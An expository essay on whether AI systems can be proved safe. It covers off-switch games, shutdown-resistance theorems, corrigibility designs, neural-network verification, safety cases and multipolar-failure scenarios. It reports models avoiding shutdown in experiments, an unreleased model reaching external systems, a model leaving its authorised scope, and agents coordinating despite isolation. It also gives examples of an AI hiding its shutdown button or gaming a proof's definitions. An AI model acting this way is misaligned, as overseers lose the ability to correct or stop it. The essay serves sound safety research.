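| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 | waits |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | waits |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | bypasses the doctor |

In this example, an AI that leans towards acting waits only if it thinks the doctor is less likely to be wrong than it is. Sometimes it should act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A superintelligence would probably consider all people as unreliable as the toddler. As it learned more, its uncertainty would shrink while people continued to make mistakes, so the theorem gives little reason to expect it to keep deferring for a century. The confidence in the table is also the AI's own estimate, so an AI that is confident but wrong about what people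 want will disable the switch when they most need it.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human isn't fully rational, the AI will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that too much uncertainty makes the AI inefficient, because it asks for permission too often. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may avoid shutdown even when the human is rational, if the two have different information. For example, an AI that has read laboratory results the doctor hasn't seen may avoid being switched off because it expects her to stop a good treatment.

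### Agents that don't care how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the problem more precise in 2024. He wanted an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that agents with quite ordinary preferences fail to meet these requirements. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out six assumptions. Five are familiar from decision theory, such as that preferences are transitive and that the agent prefers a higher chance of something better. The sixth is that the agent cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself.

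Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the expected outcome of continuing to run over that of shutting down will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 to the agent and shutting down is worth 10. If leaving the button alone gives a 50% chance of shutdown, the expected value is 55. If hiding the button cuts that chance to 10%, the expected value rises to 91. An agent that prefers shutting down will press the button itself.

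Thornley proposes removing the preference. An agent satisfies POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", if it never prefers one course of events to another that lasts for a different length of time. In a 2025 paper he proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. If hiding the button takes a day, the medical AI would treat fewer patients whether it runs for a week or a year, so it leaves the button alone. The protection is weaker if the AI can hide the button without treating fewer patients, and it depends on the AI having these unusual preferences.

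Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues tried to train such agents in 2026. The researchers rewarded small AI agents for collecting coins on a grid, where the agents could press a button to delay their shutdown. The reward encouraged them to collect as many coins as possible for each game length and to make all lengths equally likely. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

But an agent that doesn't care how long it runs misses opportunities. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long game 100, a perfectly neutral agent plays each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent delays the shutdown and collects 100. Thorstad points out that this loss in coins can grow without limit as the long game offers more. With only two possible lengths, the loss never exceeds half of what the ordinary agent collects, but with many it can be a much larger share.

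Thorstad also questions whether the problem is as serious as the theorem suggests. When he tells his dog to drop something, the dog drops it, although it would rather eat it. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an AI that respects people would care whether it was ignoring them, which violates the sixth assumption. This is a good reply to the claim that all capable agents will resist shutdown. It is less useful to somebody who wants a guarantee, because they would also need to prove that the AI respects people.

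The experiments he discusses support both sides to some extent. Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen language models, midway through a list of maths problems, that asking for another problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced that rate to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. So the models may have resisted mostly because they misunderstood, but a guarantee would have to cover misunderstandings too.

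A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár gives conditions under which a trained AI is unlikely to accept shutdown. They assume that training fixes an AI's behaviour only in the situations it has met, and that every reward function compatible with the training is equally likely. If a reward function makes a sufficiently patient AI favour shutdown in a new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the AI can keep returning to produces one that doesn't. When there are many such states, shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad objects that an AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino one just because it has never seen an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values is a poor guide to how the agent will behave. The equal-likelihood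 assumption is hard to believe, but rejecting it doesn't show that a trained AI will accept shutdown.

Another proposal is to make shutdown the AI's goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes an AI inside an inner sandbox that wants to press a shutdown button and can reach it only by breaking out. An AI that became capable enough to break out would switch itself off before it was dangerous. The paper's informal theorem assumes that some level of ability below every dangerous level is enough to reach the button, that the AI's abilities never jump past that level, that the AI has the intended goal, and that people don't ignore a shutdown and carry on. The proposal is most useful as a warning system, because the result depends on how people respond to a shutdown.

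### Ranking obedience above usefulness

Designers can also build obedience directly into the criterion. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer to an agent of any capability and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. The agent also gains an incentive to protect the layer. But in a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break it.

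Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the criterion into five scores, in descending order of weight:

1. waiting for human approval, with +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task, with a score between −*B* and *B*

The weights prevent the lower scores from outweighing approval. For example, if *B* = 1 and every irreversible action gets the full penalty, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy his conditions. The AI then loses 14 points by acting without approval and gains at most 13 (8 for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for the task), so it waits.

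The off switch doesn't appear in this sum because the second score is always zero. For a single round, Nayebi defines a switch as working if pressing it leads to an "off" state, but he counts whatever state results from pressing it as "off", so the switch works in every state. A useful version would need a definition of "off" that doesn't depend on the switch having been pressed.

Nayebi also proves that, for one round, small errors do limited damage. If ε is the combined error from imperfect scores and imperfect planning, then with the weights above, the probability that the AI acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most about 2.3ε. An error of 0.001 therefore gives a probability of at most about 0.23%. His abstract describes the errors in the scores as mean-squared errors, but the theorem requires them to be small in *every* possible history. The result depends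 mostly on this assumption, and a learned score may be accurate on average but badly wrong in a situation nobody has seen before.

The extension to many rounds is much weaker. Let γ now be the discount factor, so that a reward one round later counts γ times as much. Nayebi requires the safety margins to exceed anything the AI could gain in later rounds. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and the largest possible reward per round is more than four times that weight. His condition therefore implies

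8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, and hence γ < 1/9.

Whatever weights are chosen, the AI has to be so short-sighted that a reward ten rounds away counts for less than a three-billionth of an immediate one. The bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1), where *T* is the number of rounds. For ten rounds, this factor is more than 435 million. The proof would have to guarantee extraordinarily small errors for the bound to be useful over ten rounds, let alone a century.

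Nayebi also models a gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If none of the failures above occurs, the chance that the meter exceeds λ is at most e^(−λ²/(2*T*)), where *T* is the number of rounds. Since λ can't be more than 1, this bound is never below about 61%, and for 100 rounds it is at least 99.5%.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible AI can still do more harm than good. To show that his own design is beneficial in a single round, he uses a theorem from *Human Control* (2023) and assumes that the human is vigilant. This means she switches the AI off whenever, given what she knows, she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown. To be vigilant with the medical AI, she would have to judge treatments that she may not understand.

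The theorem also does not establish that successors will be obedient. Nayebi assumes that every AI the system creates inherits the same five scores, which is the kind of result Yudkowsky wanted to prove about self-modification. If an attacker can replace those scores, an argument like the one for the harm checker shows that no algorithm can determine, for every resulting AI, whether it will ever disobey. Nayebi shows that checking becomes feasible for a limited number of steps, and has in mind safety tests that cover thousands of words or word fragments.

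Researchers haven't settled whether an AI would remain corrigible without such an assumption. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that a roughly corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that capable agents usually treat their goals as settled and therefore regard human vetoes as an obstacle, but it acknowledges that no existing result shows which view is right. It also cites Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's proof that, for some learning algorithms, repeated interruptions don't distort what the AI eventually learns. That guarantee holds only in the limit of endless learning, so it doesn't establish how the AI will behave in any given year.

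## Whether such properties can be proved of trained networks

The theorems about idealised agents start from an explicitly written criterion, but the AI systems that companies build are neural networks, which have no such criterion written into them. A network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the network's many weights until its outputs score well, but it doesn't label any of them as a goal.

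*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) expressed the hope that people could verify the designs of AI systems, particularly designs with separate modules for predictions, utility functions and other components. In such a design, the agent theorem's rules for learning, finding what matters and deciding would each be a piece of code that somebody could examine. In a trained network, these rules exist only as patterns spread across the weights, if they exist at all.

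### What "tries" could mean for a network

An agent guarantee for a network needs a mathematical version of "tries to do X". One candidate is that the network acts as if it were maximising some criterion. Write π(*h*) for what the network does after history *h*, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

The network always maximises this *U*, and so would a network that poisons its patients, so the statement is true but worthless.

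Somebody could instead fix *U* in advance, for example as the patient's chance of recovery, and require the network always to take the best action by that measure. The claim that the network meets this requirement is substantial, but a single misread scan makes it false. Its failure also wouldn't show whether the cause was error or malice, since a network that misreads the scan may prescribe the same dose as one that is trying to kill the patient.

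A third candidate requires that some part of the network's internals represents the goal and that the rest works towards it. This is closest to what people mean by "trying", but researchers have no agreed test for when a pattern of activity is a goal. An AI that had learned doctors' aims in order to deceive them would represent those aims just as well as an AI that shared them.

Some critics doubt that a better definition would help. They argue that whether an AI serves someone's intentions depends on the person and the circumstances as well as the AI. Following an instruction to the letter may be good service or negligence, depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model's weights. This objection is convincing for a broad property like "Friendly" but much weaker for narrow ones, such as never opening a patient's file without permission.

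### Five challenges for verified AI

Stating the property is only one of the difficulties. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. They describe five challenges, mostly with examples from self-driving cars:

- **Modelling the environment.** In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. An over-approximation that lets other drivers do almost anything would produce so many false alarms that it would be useless.
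- **Specifying the requirement.** Part of the car's software has to tell humans from other objects, and it is unclear what a formal specification of that task would look like.
- **Modelling a system that learns.** A C program stays the same while somebody verifies it, whereas a learning system changes with new data. Even a frozen network with thousands of parameters is hard to model.
- **Building fast enough tools.** Most verification methods answer yes or no. For a car, people also want to know how likely a failure is and how large the safety margin is, and the model has to combine software, moving machinery and human beings.
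- **Designing for correctness.** Ideally, training would produce a network that meets the specification from the start. Engineers would also need a theory of how to combine learned and ordinary components, which did not exist.

For the second challenge, Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying what the whole car should do, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object while it moves, rather than what the image recogniser should do. This is sensible for a car, but distance depends on the car's surroundings, so the proof needs a model of the traffic. That turns an agent guarantee into an outcome guarantee. The approach also requires a property as easy to measure as distance, and nobody has found an equivalent for friendliness.

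### Bounding the output of one layer

Verifiers for neural networks mostly answer a narrower question, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states formally. Given a network Φ, a set *X* of inputs and a set *S* of unsafe outputs, show that

Φ(*x*) ∉ *S* for every *x* in *X*.

*X* might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most a tiny amount in each pixel. There are too many of these images to test one by one, so the verifier passes the whole set through the network at once.

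An example that *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) takes from Gehr and colleagues is small enough to work out by hand. A layer receives *x*₁, which lies between 0 and 2, and *x*₂, which lies between 1 and 3. One of its outputs starts as

*y* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂,

and the layer then replaces *y* with 0 if it is negative, a step known as a ReLU. Suppose that any output above 2.5 is unsafe. The lowest possible *y* is 2 × 0 − 3 = −3 and the highest is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so the output lies between 0 and 3. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out an unsafe output.

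The bound is loose because it treats the inputs as unrelated. In the example they partly move together:

*x*₁ = 1 + *a*/2 + *b*/2 and *x*₂ = 2 + *a*/2 + *c*/2,

where *a*, *b* and *c* vary independently between −1 and 1. Substituting these gives *y* = *a*/2 + *b* − *c*/2, which lies between −2 and 2. The output is therefore never above 2, and the layer is provably safe.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this for every layer, and the bounds usually get looser with each one. If they become too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU passes its input on or replaces it with zero. A network with 300 ReLUs may have up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. The general problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for every network. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. They should never approve an unsafe network,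 but they sometimes fail to approve a safe one.

### What the best verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results. A tool settles a problem by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. These are some of the results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

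| Task of the network | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets a stated condition for a whole range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence's variants get the right class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Recognising images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label | 123 of 200 |
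| Recognising images with an older design | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of the pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |

The sentence sorters are the closest of these to a chatbot. They are meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks for medical advice that could be dangerous. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the small network that reads those numbers. The property was false in 662 of the 1,080 cases. Some of the violating points may not correspond to any real sentence, because the region also contains points between the sentences.

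Another set of problems, on control tasks with two to six variables, comes closer to a long-term guarantee. The tools must prove or refute that a safety condition is an invariant over the whole range of states. The winning tool settled all twelve cases, proving six and refuting six. But these networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the lasting guarantees needed a small world model, which the problems supply as equations for how the controlled system moves.

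Verifiers make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the overall winner. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so some of these results may be wrong too, although it may just be better at transformers. Incorrect claims of proof would be hard to detect here because the designers of the transformer problems had removed most cases with known violations. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that others can check, as the seL4 team did for their kernel.

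The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and comes from a 2022 problem set. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, about 1,300 times as many. Developers of today's leading models mostly don't publish parameter counts.

The inputs may be a greater difficulty than the size of the network. A photo has obvious neighbours, namely photos with slightly different pixels, but a text, which is what a language model takes as input, does not. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try all of them. A proof about all inputs is therefore practical only if the inputs have a structure that the verifier can use, such as a simple grammar.

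Designers could also force the network's output to change only gradually with its input, which makes bounds easier to prove. But *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this prevents the abrupt changes in output that many tasks require. For example, a medical AI should read "do not give morphine" as the opposite of "give morphine".

Some researchers have applied these methods to parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proved bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The bounds concern attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier word gets, in the first two of the model's twelve layers. They hold only for small neighbourhoods around five sample inputs. This is real progress towards handling larger networks, but none of the properties in this research or in the competition concerns a network's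 goals.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A verifier has to consider so many cases partly because it has no information about how the network works. Gross and colleagues tested whether such information could shorten a proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small transformers to pick the largest number from a list, and tried to prove a lower bound on the transformers' accuracy.

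A brute-force proof requires running the network on every possible list. This is feasible for lists of four numbers below 64, since there are about 17 million of them, but not for lists of twenty, since there are about 10^36. Somebody who knows how the network finds the largest number can reason about many lists at once.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They also found that the tightness of the bound can be used to judge an explanation of the network, because a proof based on a wrong explanation yields a loose bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) mentions further work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and treats the method mainly as a way to grade explanations.

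The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". Any explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise. If 100 such effects each shift the output by 0.01 in random directions, they typically add up to about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which adds up to 1. In a network with billions of weights, the resulting bound would be too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees for the typical case might avoid this problem.

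### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on replacing proofs with heuristic arguments. These derive an estimate from a network's weights and can treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

The small layer from the earlier example shows how this works. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Then *y* has mean 0 and variance ½. If *y* followed a bell curve, its average after the ReLU would be

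√½ / √(2π) ≈ 0.282.

The true average is 7/24, or about 0.292. Estimating it by running the layer on random inputs would take roughly 1,800 inputs for the typical error to be this small. The calculation needed none, but it doesn't prove anything, because it wrongly assumes that *y* follows a bell curve.

ARC's method for larger networks passes similar statistics from layer to layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows in theory and in experiments that this method needs substantially less computation than sampling. The result is for untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of network, with random weights. An earlier project, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, also beat simple sampling by using knowledge of a model's internals. The team then moved to random networks because they are simpler.

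ARC hopes to use such estimates for disasters too rare to show up in tests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account, describes a plan to record each structure the network learns during training, use these records to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the network until the estimate is low enough.

Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and nobody could run enough tests to see it. Somebody who understands the model could estimate each condition's probability separately from a few million runs and multiply the three. But if training has linked the conditions, so that one trigger sets off all three, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.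 A model that had learned to hide its intentions could contain such a link.

ARC conjectures that a link like this always has a reason, and that somebody can describe it and include it in the estimate. According to the account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC wants to watch the training because most cryptographers believe it's possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, examining them after training would be hopeless.

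*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing estimates of rare behaviour have no guarantee of accuracy, and tries to provide bounds that have one. But even a perfect estimator would need a definition of catastrophe. According to the ARC account, the plan requires a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, and choosing this function is the most neglected part of the agenda. The function would have to distinguish an AI that improves the world from one that only makes its user think it does.

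### AI systems that write proofs

Until recently, finding proofs was a serious bottleneck, as the length of seL4's proof shows. AI systems are now taking over much of this work.

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell without expert review whether such proofs are correct. By August, the company had largely found a way around this difficulty. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an early version of the company's model Astra solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems.

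*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a proof assistant like the one used for seL4. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten proofs contains "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

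Proofs about software are also getting easier, although the available results come from weaker models. *ConVer* (2026) tests language models that write contracts, which state what each part of a program requires and what it guarantees in return. A conventional verifier then checks the contracts. The best of three models succeeded on seven of eleven programs from the VerifyThis set. All three failed on the other four, which needed complicated invariants across several parts of the program.

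The second-best tool in the 2026 network verification competition is also largely the work of an AI. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition.

These advances weaken the old objection that nobody could write such long proofs. They help less with stating what to prove. Mathematicians had agreed on the wording of their open problems years before an AI solved them, but there is no agreed formal statement of "tries to be Friendly". A proof assistant also checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is useful. For example, if an AI has to prove that every valid prescription is below the lethal dose, and it may define "valid" itself, it could choose a definition that excludes every prescription. The theorem would be true and the proof correct,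 but patients would be no safer.

Proofs that are easy to produce can still help people improve a specification. Before relying on the specification, they could ask an AI to prove that it permits something terrible, such as keeping everyone sedated in a bunker. If the AI succeeds, they know they have to rewrite the specification, but they learn much less if it fails, because there may be loopholes that neither they nor the AI thought to look for.

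### What developers rely on instead

Companies have adopted rules for managing risks from their models without waiting for proofs about the networks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, names the company's Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules, as the foundation for managing the most serious of these risks.

Developers are also taking an interest in safety cases, and in September 2026 OpenAI published the post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

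A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence. For the medical AI, the argument might be that the AI doesn't try to leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, and that it couldn't leave if it tried. Engineers have only tests to support the first claim, which is about an agent property of a trained network. They could support part of the second with a proof like seL4's, because it is about ordinary software.

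Recent incidents show that both claims can fail. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. In response, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards.

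In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent guarantee would cover something close to this property, and a few failures were enough to disprove it for this model. Passing the tests would have been much weaker evidence that the property held. By the rule for repeated trials, even 10,000 tests without a failure could not rule out almost 300 oversteps a day by an AI performing a million similar tasks daily.

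## From a well-behaved AI to a good future

Suppose that engineers overcome these difficulties and prove the agent guarantee for the medical AI. The theorem covers how the AI chooses its actions and doesn't mention anybody's actual health, so it doesn't yet imply that anyone is better off. To conclude that humanity fares well, we need at least five more premises:

1. **Knowledge.** The AI's estimates are accurate enough in the decisions that matter most.
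2. **Criterion.** The futures that score highly are futures that people would endorse.
3. **Influence.** The AI has enough power to bring about what it chooses.
4. **Other actors.** Other AIs and people don't undo the result or do as much damage elsewhere.
5. **Institutions.** People can still get a share of what the AI produces, and can still vote, sue and protest when something goes wrong.

In the chess argument, most of these premises come from the rules of the game, but in the open world any one can fail while the others hold. For example, the AI might find a cure that governments ban. A rival's AI might release a new disease. Or the cure might reach the market after AI has replaced most workers, who then can't afford it.

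If each of the five premises has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is at least 75%, because the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%. The chance of a good future may be higher, since a false premise doesn't always lead to disaster. But making one premise more likely to be true can make the failure of another worse. Giving the AI more power, for example, supports the premise about influence but makes any mistake in the criterion more harmful.

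### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers who verify large systems have a standard method for handling premises like these, called assume-guarantee reasoning. They verify each component separately, under stated assumptions about its surroundings, and then check that the surroundings meet those assumptions. Write ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ for the claim that whenever component *M* runs in surroundings that satisfy *A*, the result satisfies *G*. For two components, the simplest rule is:

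> If ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*G*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*A*⟩, then ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⟨*G*⟩.

Here "true" means the claim needs no assumption, and ∥ means the components run in parallel. Each assumption about a component's surroundings must either be guaranteed by another component or be justified with evidence.

Let *M*₁ be the medical AI, *M*₂ the rest of the world, and *G* the statement that humanity fares well. The five premises then belong in *A*. Three of them, on influence, other actors and institutions, are about the AI's surroundings. The other two, on knowledge and the criterion, concern both the AI and its surroundings, because the AI's estimates have to match the world and its criterion has to match what people want. Nobody can establish either match by examining the chip alone.

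The rule also requires showing that *M*₂ satisfies *A*. Here *M*₂ is the rest of the world, which nobody built to a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that solving the technical problems of AI safety is not enough unless people adopt the solutions globally.

The hospital example shows how verified components can fail together. The proof that the painkiller stays at or below 10 units assumes that everyone except the AI adds at most 1 unit an hour. Suppose the hospital installs a second AI, with the same proof, to prescribe the same drug for another condition. If an hour starts with 8 units and the two AIs and the nurse each add 1, the level reaches 11. Both AIs followed their verified rules, but the assumption in each proof was false because the nurse and the other AI together added 2 units.

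The hospital can fix this by limiting each AI to half a unit and having each proof allow for up to 1.5 units from everyone else. It can do this because it knows who gives the patient drugs, but there is no comparable list of everyone who might affect humanity's future.

Sometimes two components each rely on the other. Suppose two military AIs each guarantee not to attack as long as the other hasn't attacked. If neither has attacked so far, neither attacks at the next step, so by induction neither ever attacks. This kind of circular reasoning works for safety properties, so mutual guarantees can preserve an existing peace. But it can fail for liveness properties, so such guarantees may not be enough to create peace. For example, if each AI guarantees to disarm once the other has disarmed, both can satisfy this guarantee forever without disarming.

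### Ten faithful AIs

The premise about other actors can fail even if nobody is hostile and every AI does exactly what its owner wants. Suppose that ten people each own an AI, and each AI can take an action that gains its owner 1 and costs all ten owners 0.2 each. The action might be drawing water from a shared lake. An AI that acts gains 1 for its owner and costs him 0.2, so he is better off by 0.8. This is true whatever the other AIs do:

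| Number of other AIs that act | Owner's result if his AI doesn't act | Owner's result if it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 9 | −1.8 | −1.0 |

All ten AIs therefore act, and every owner ends up with 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1. If none had acted, every owner would have had 0. A proof that each AI serves its owner faithfully would be correct and would also help predict the bad result.

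More generally, let the action gain its owner *g* and cost each of *n* owners *c*. Faithful AIs make everyone worse off whenever

*c* < *g* < *nc*.

With the same gain and cost but only four owners, each would end up 0.2 better off. Whether the result is good depends on *n*, which isn't a property of any of the AIs.

A faithful AI would also look for a way to avoid the −1 outcome, because its owner prefers 0. The ten AIs could sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. If any one of them refused, every owner would get −1 instead of 0, so every AI has a reason to sign. A contract among fewer AIs is less stable. If six refrain and four act, the owners of the six get −0.8 each, which is better than −1, but the owners of the other four get +0.2 each, so every AI would rather be one of the four.

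Somebody also has to enforce the contract, since an AI that breaks it gains 0.8 for its owner. A fine of more than 0.8 would be enough if a court can detect the breach and collect the money, so the premise about other actors depends on the premise about institutions. AIs can also coordinate without permission. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, done for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in August that OpenAI agents had done so even though they were meant to be isolated from each other.

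### Multipolar failure

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how humanity could die out without any single AI or person being responsible. "Multipolar" means that several powers have advanced AI rather than one. In the paper's main story, companies adopt software that takes over the work of managers, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs no supplies from any company outside it. Each roughly maximises production in its industry. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines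 don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of losing their customers to digital currencies, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper. Humanity dies out each time. He attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which he considers a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody distracts one walker, that walker catches up with the others, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. If competition works like this, shutting down one dangerous company may only make room for another.

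The retellings illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, since the same author chose all the endings. Critics also object that the AIs in the story don't serve their owners, because shareholders want breathable air and don't value production for its own sake. A faithful AI manager would warn its board where things were heading, and if food ran short, it would work as hard to secure food as it had to build factories. Some critics expect faithful AIs to be better than people at designing agreements that prevent such disasters.

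Defenders of the story answer that boards would tell their AI managers to stop asking for approval, because a company that waits for its board loses deals to one that doesn't. Even if every board wanted all companies to slow down, none could do so alone without losing deals. Defenders also point out that faithfulness comes in degrees. An AI that makes the decision its board would want 99.99% of the time still makes about 100 wrong decisions in a million.

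The ten-owner example supports the defenders on one point by showing that faithful AIs can produce a result every owner regrets. The condition *c* < *g* < *nc* even allows a catastrophe when there are many companies, since each one's share of the damage can be tiny. But the critics are right that a larger shared loss gives everyone a stronger reason to agree on limits. The story holds only if negotiations fail even when everyone's survival is at stake.

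Another disagreement is about how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose the companies that do so make up half the economy and grow by 9% a year, while the rest grow by 10%. The considerate companies' share falls to 29% after a century and to about 1% after five centuries. But if supporting humanity takes a fixed amount of resources, the cost becomes negligible as the economy grows, and the considerate companies keep most of their share. Critics of the story expect the cost to be tiny in the long run. The defenders' best reply is that ruthless companies might win early on, while the cost still matters.

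Critch recommends both giving AIs strong preferences against human extinction and reducing competitive pressure. A guarantee about an agent could help with the preferences, but the right level of competition is a property of an economy.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) mainly challenges the premise about institutions. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people. In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending, and about 60% of the country's output goes to workers. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, and they need police and soldiers, who might refuse to shoot at a crowd. Governments that can live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. If AI does nearly all the work, every government could be in that position.

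People can lose influence to different degrees. In a milder case, they remain wealthy, but AIs make most economic decisions and most production serves purposes that have little to do with what people want. In an extreme case, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

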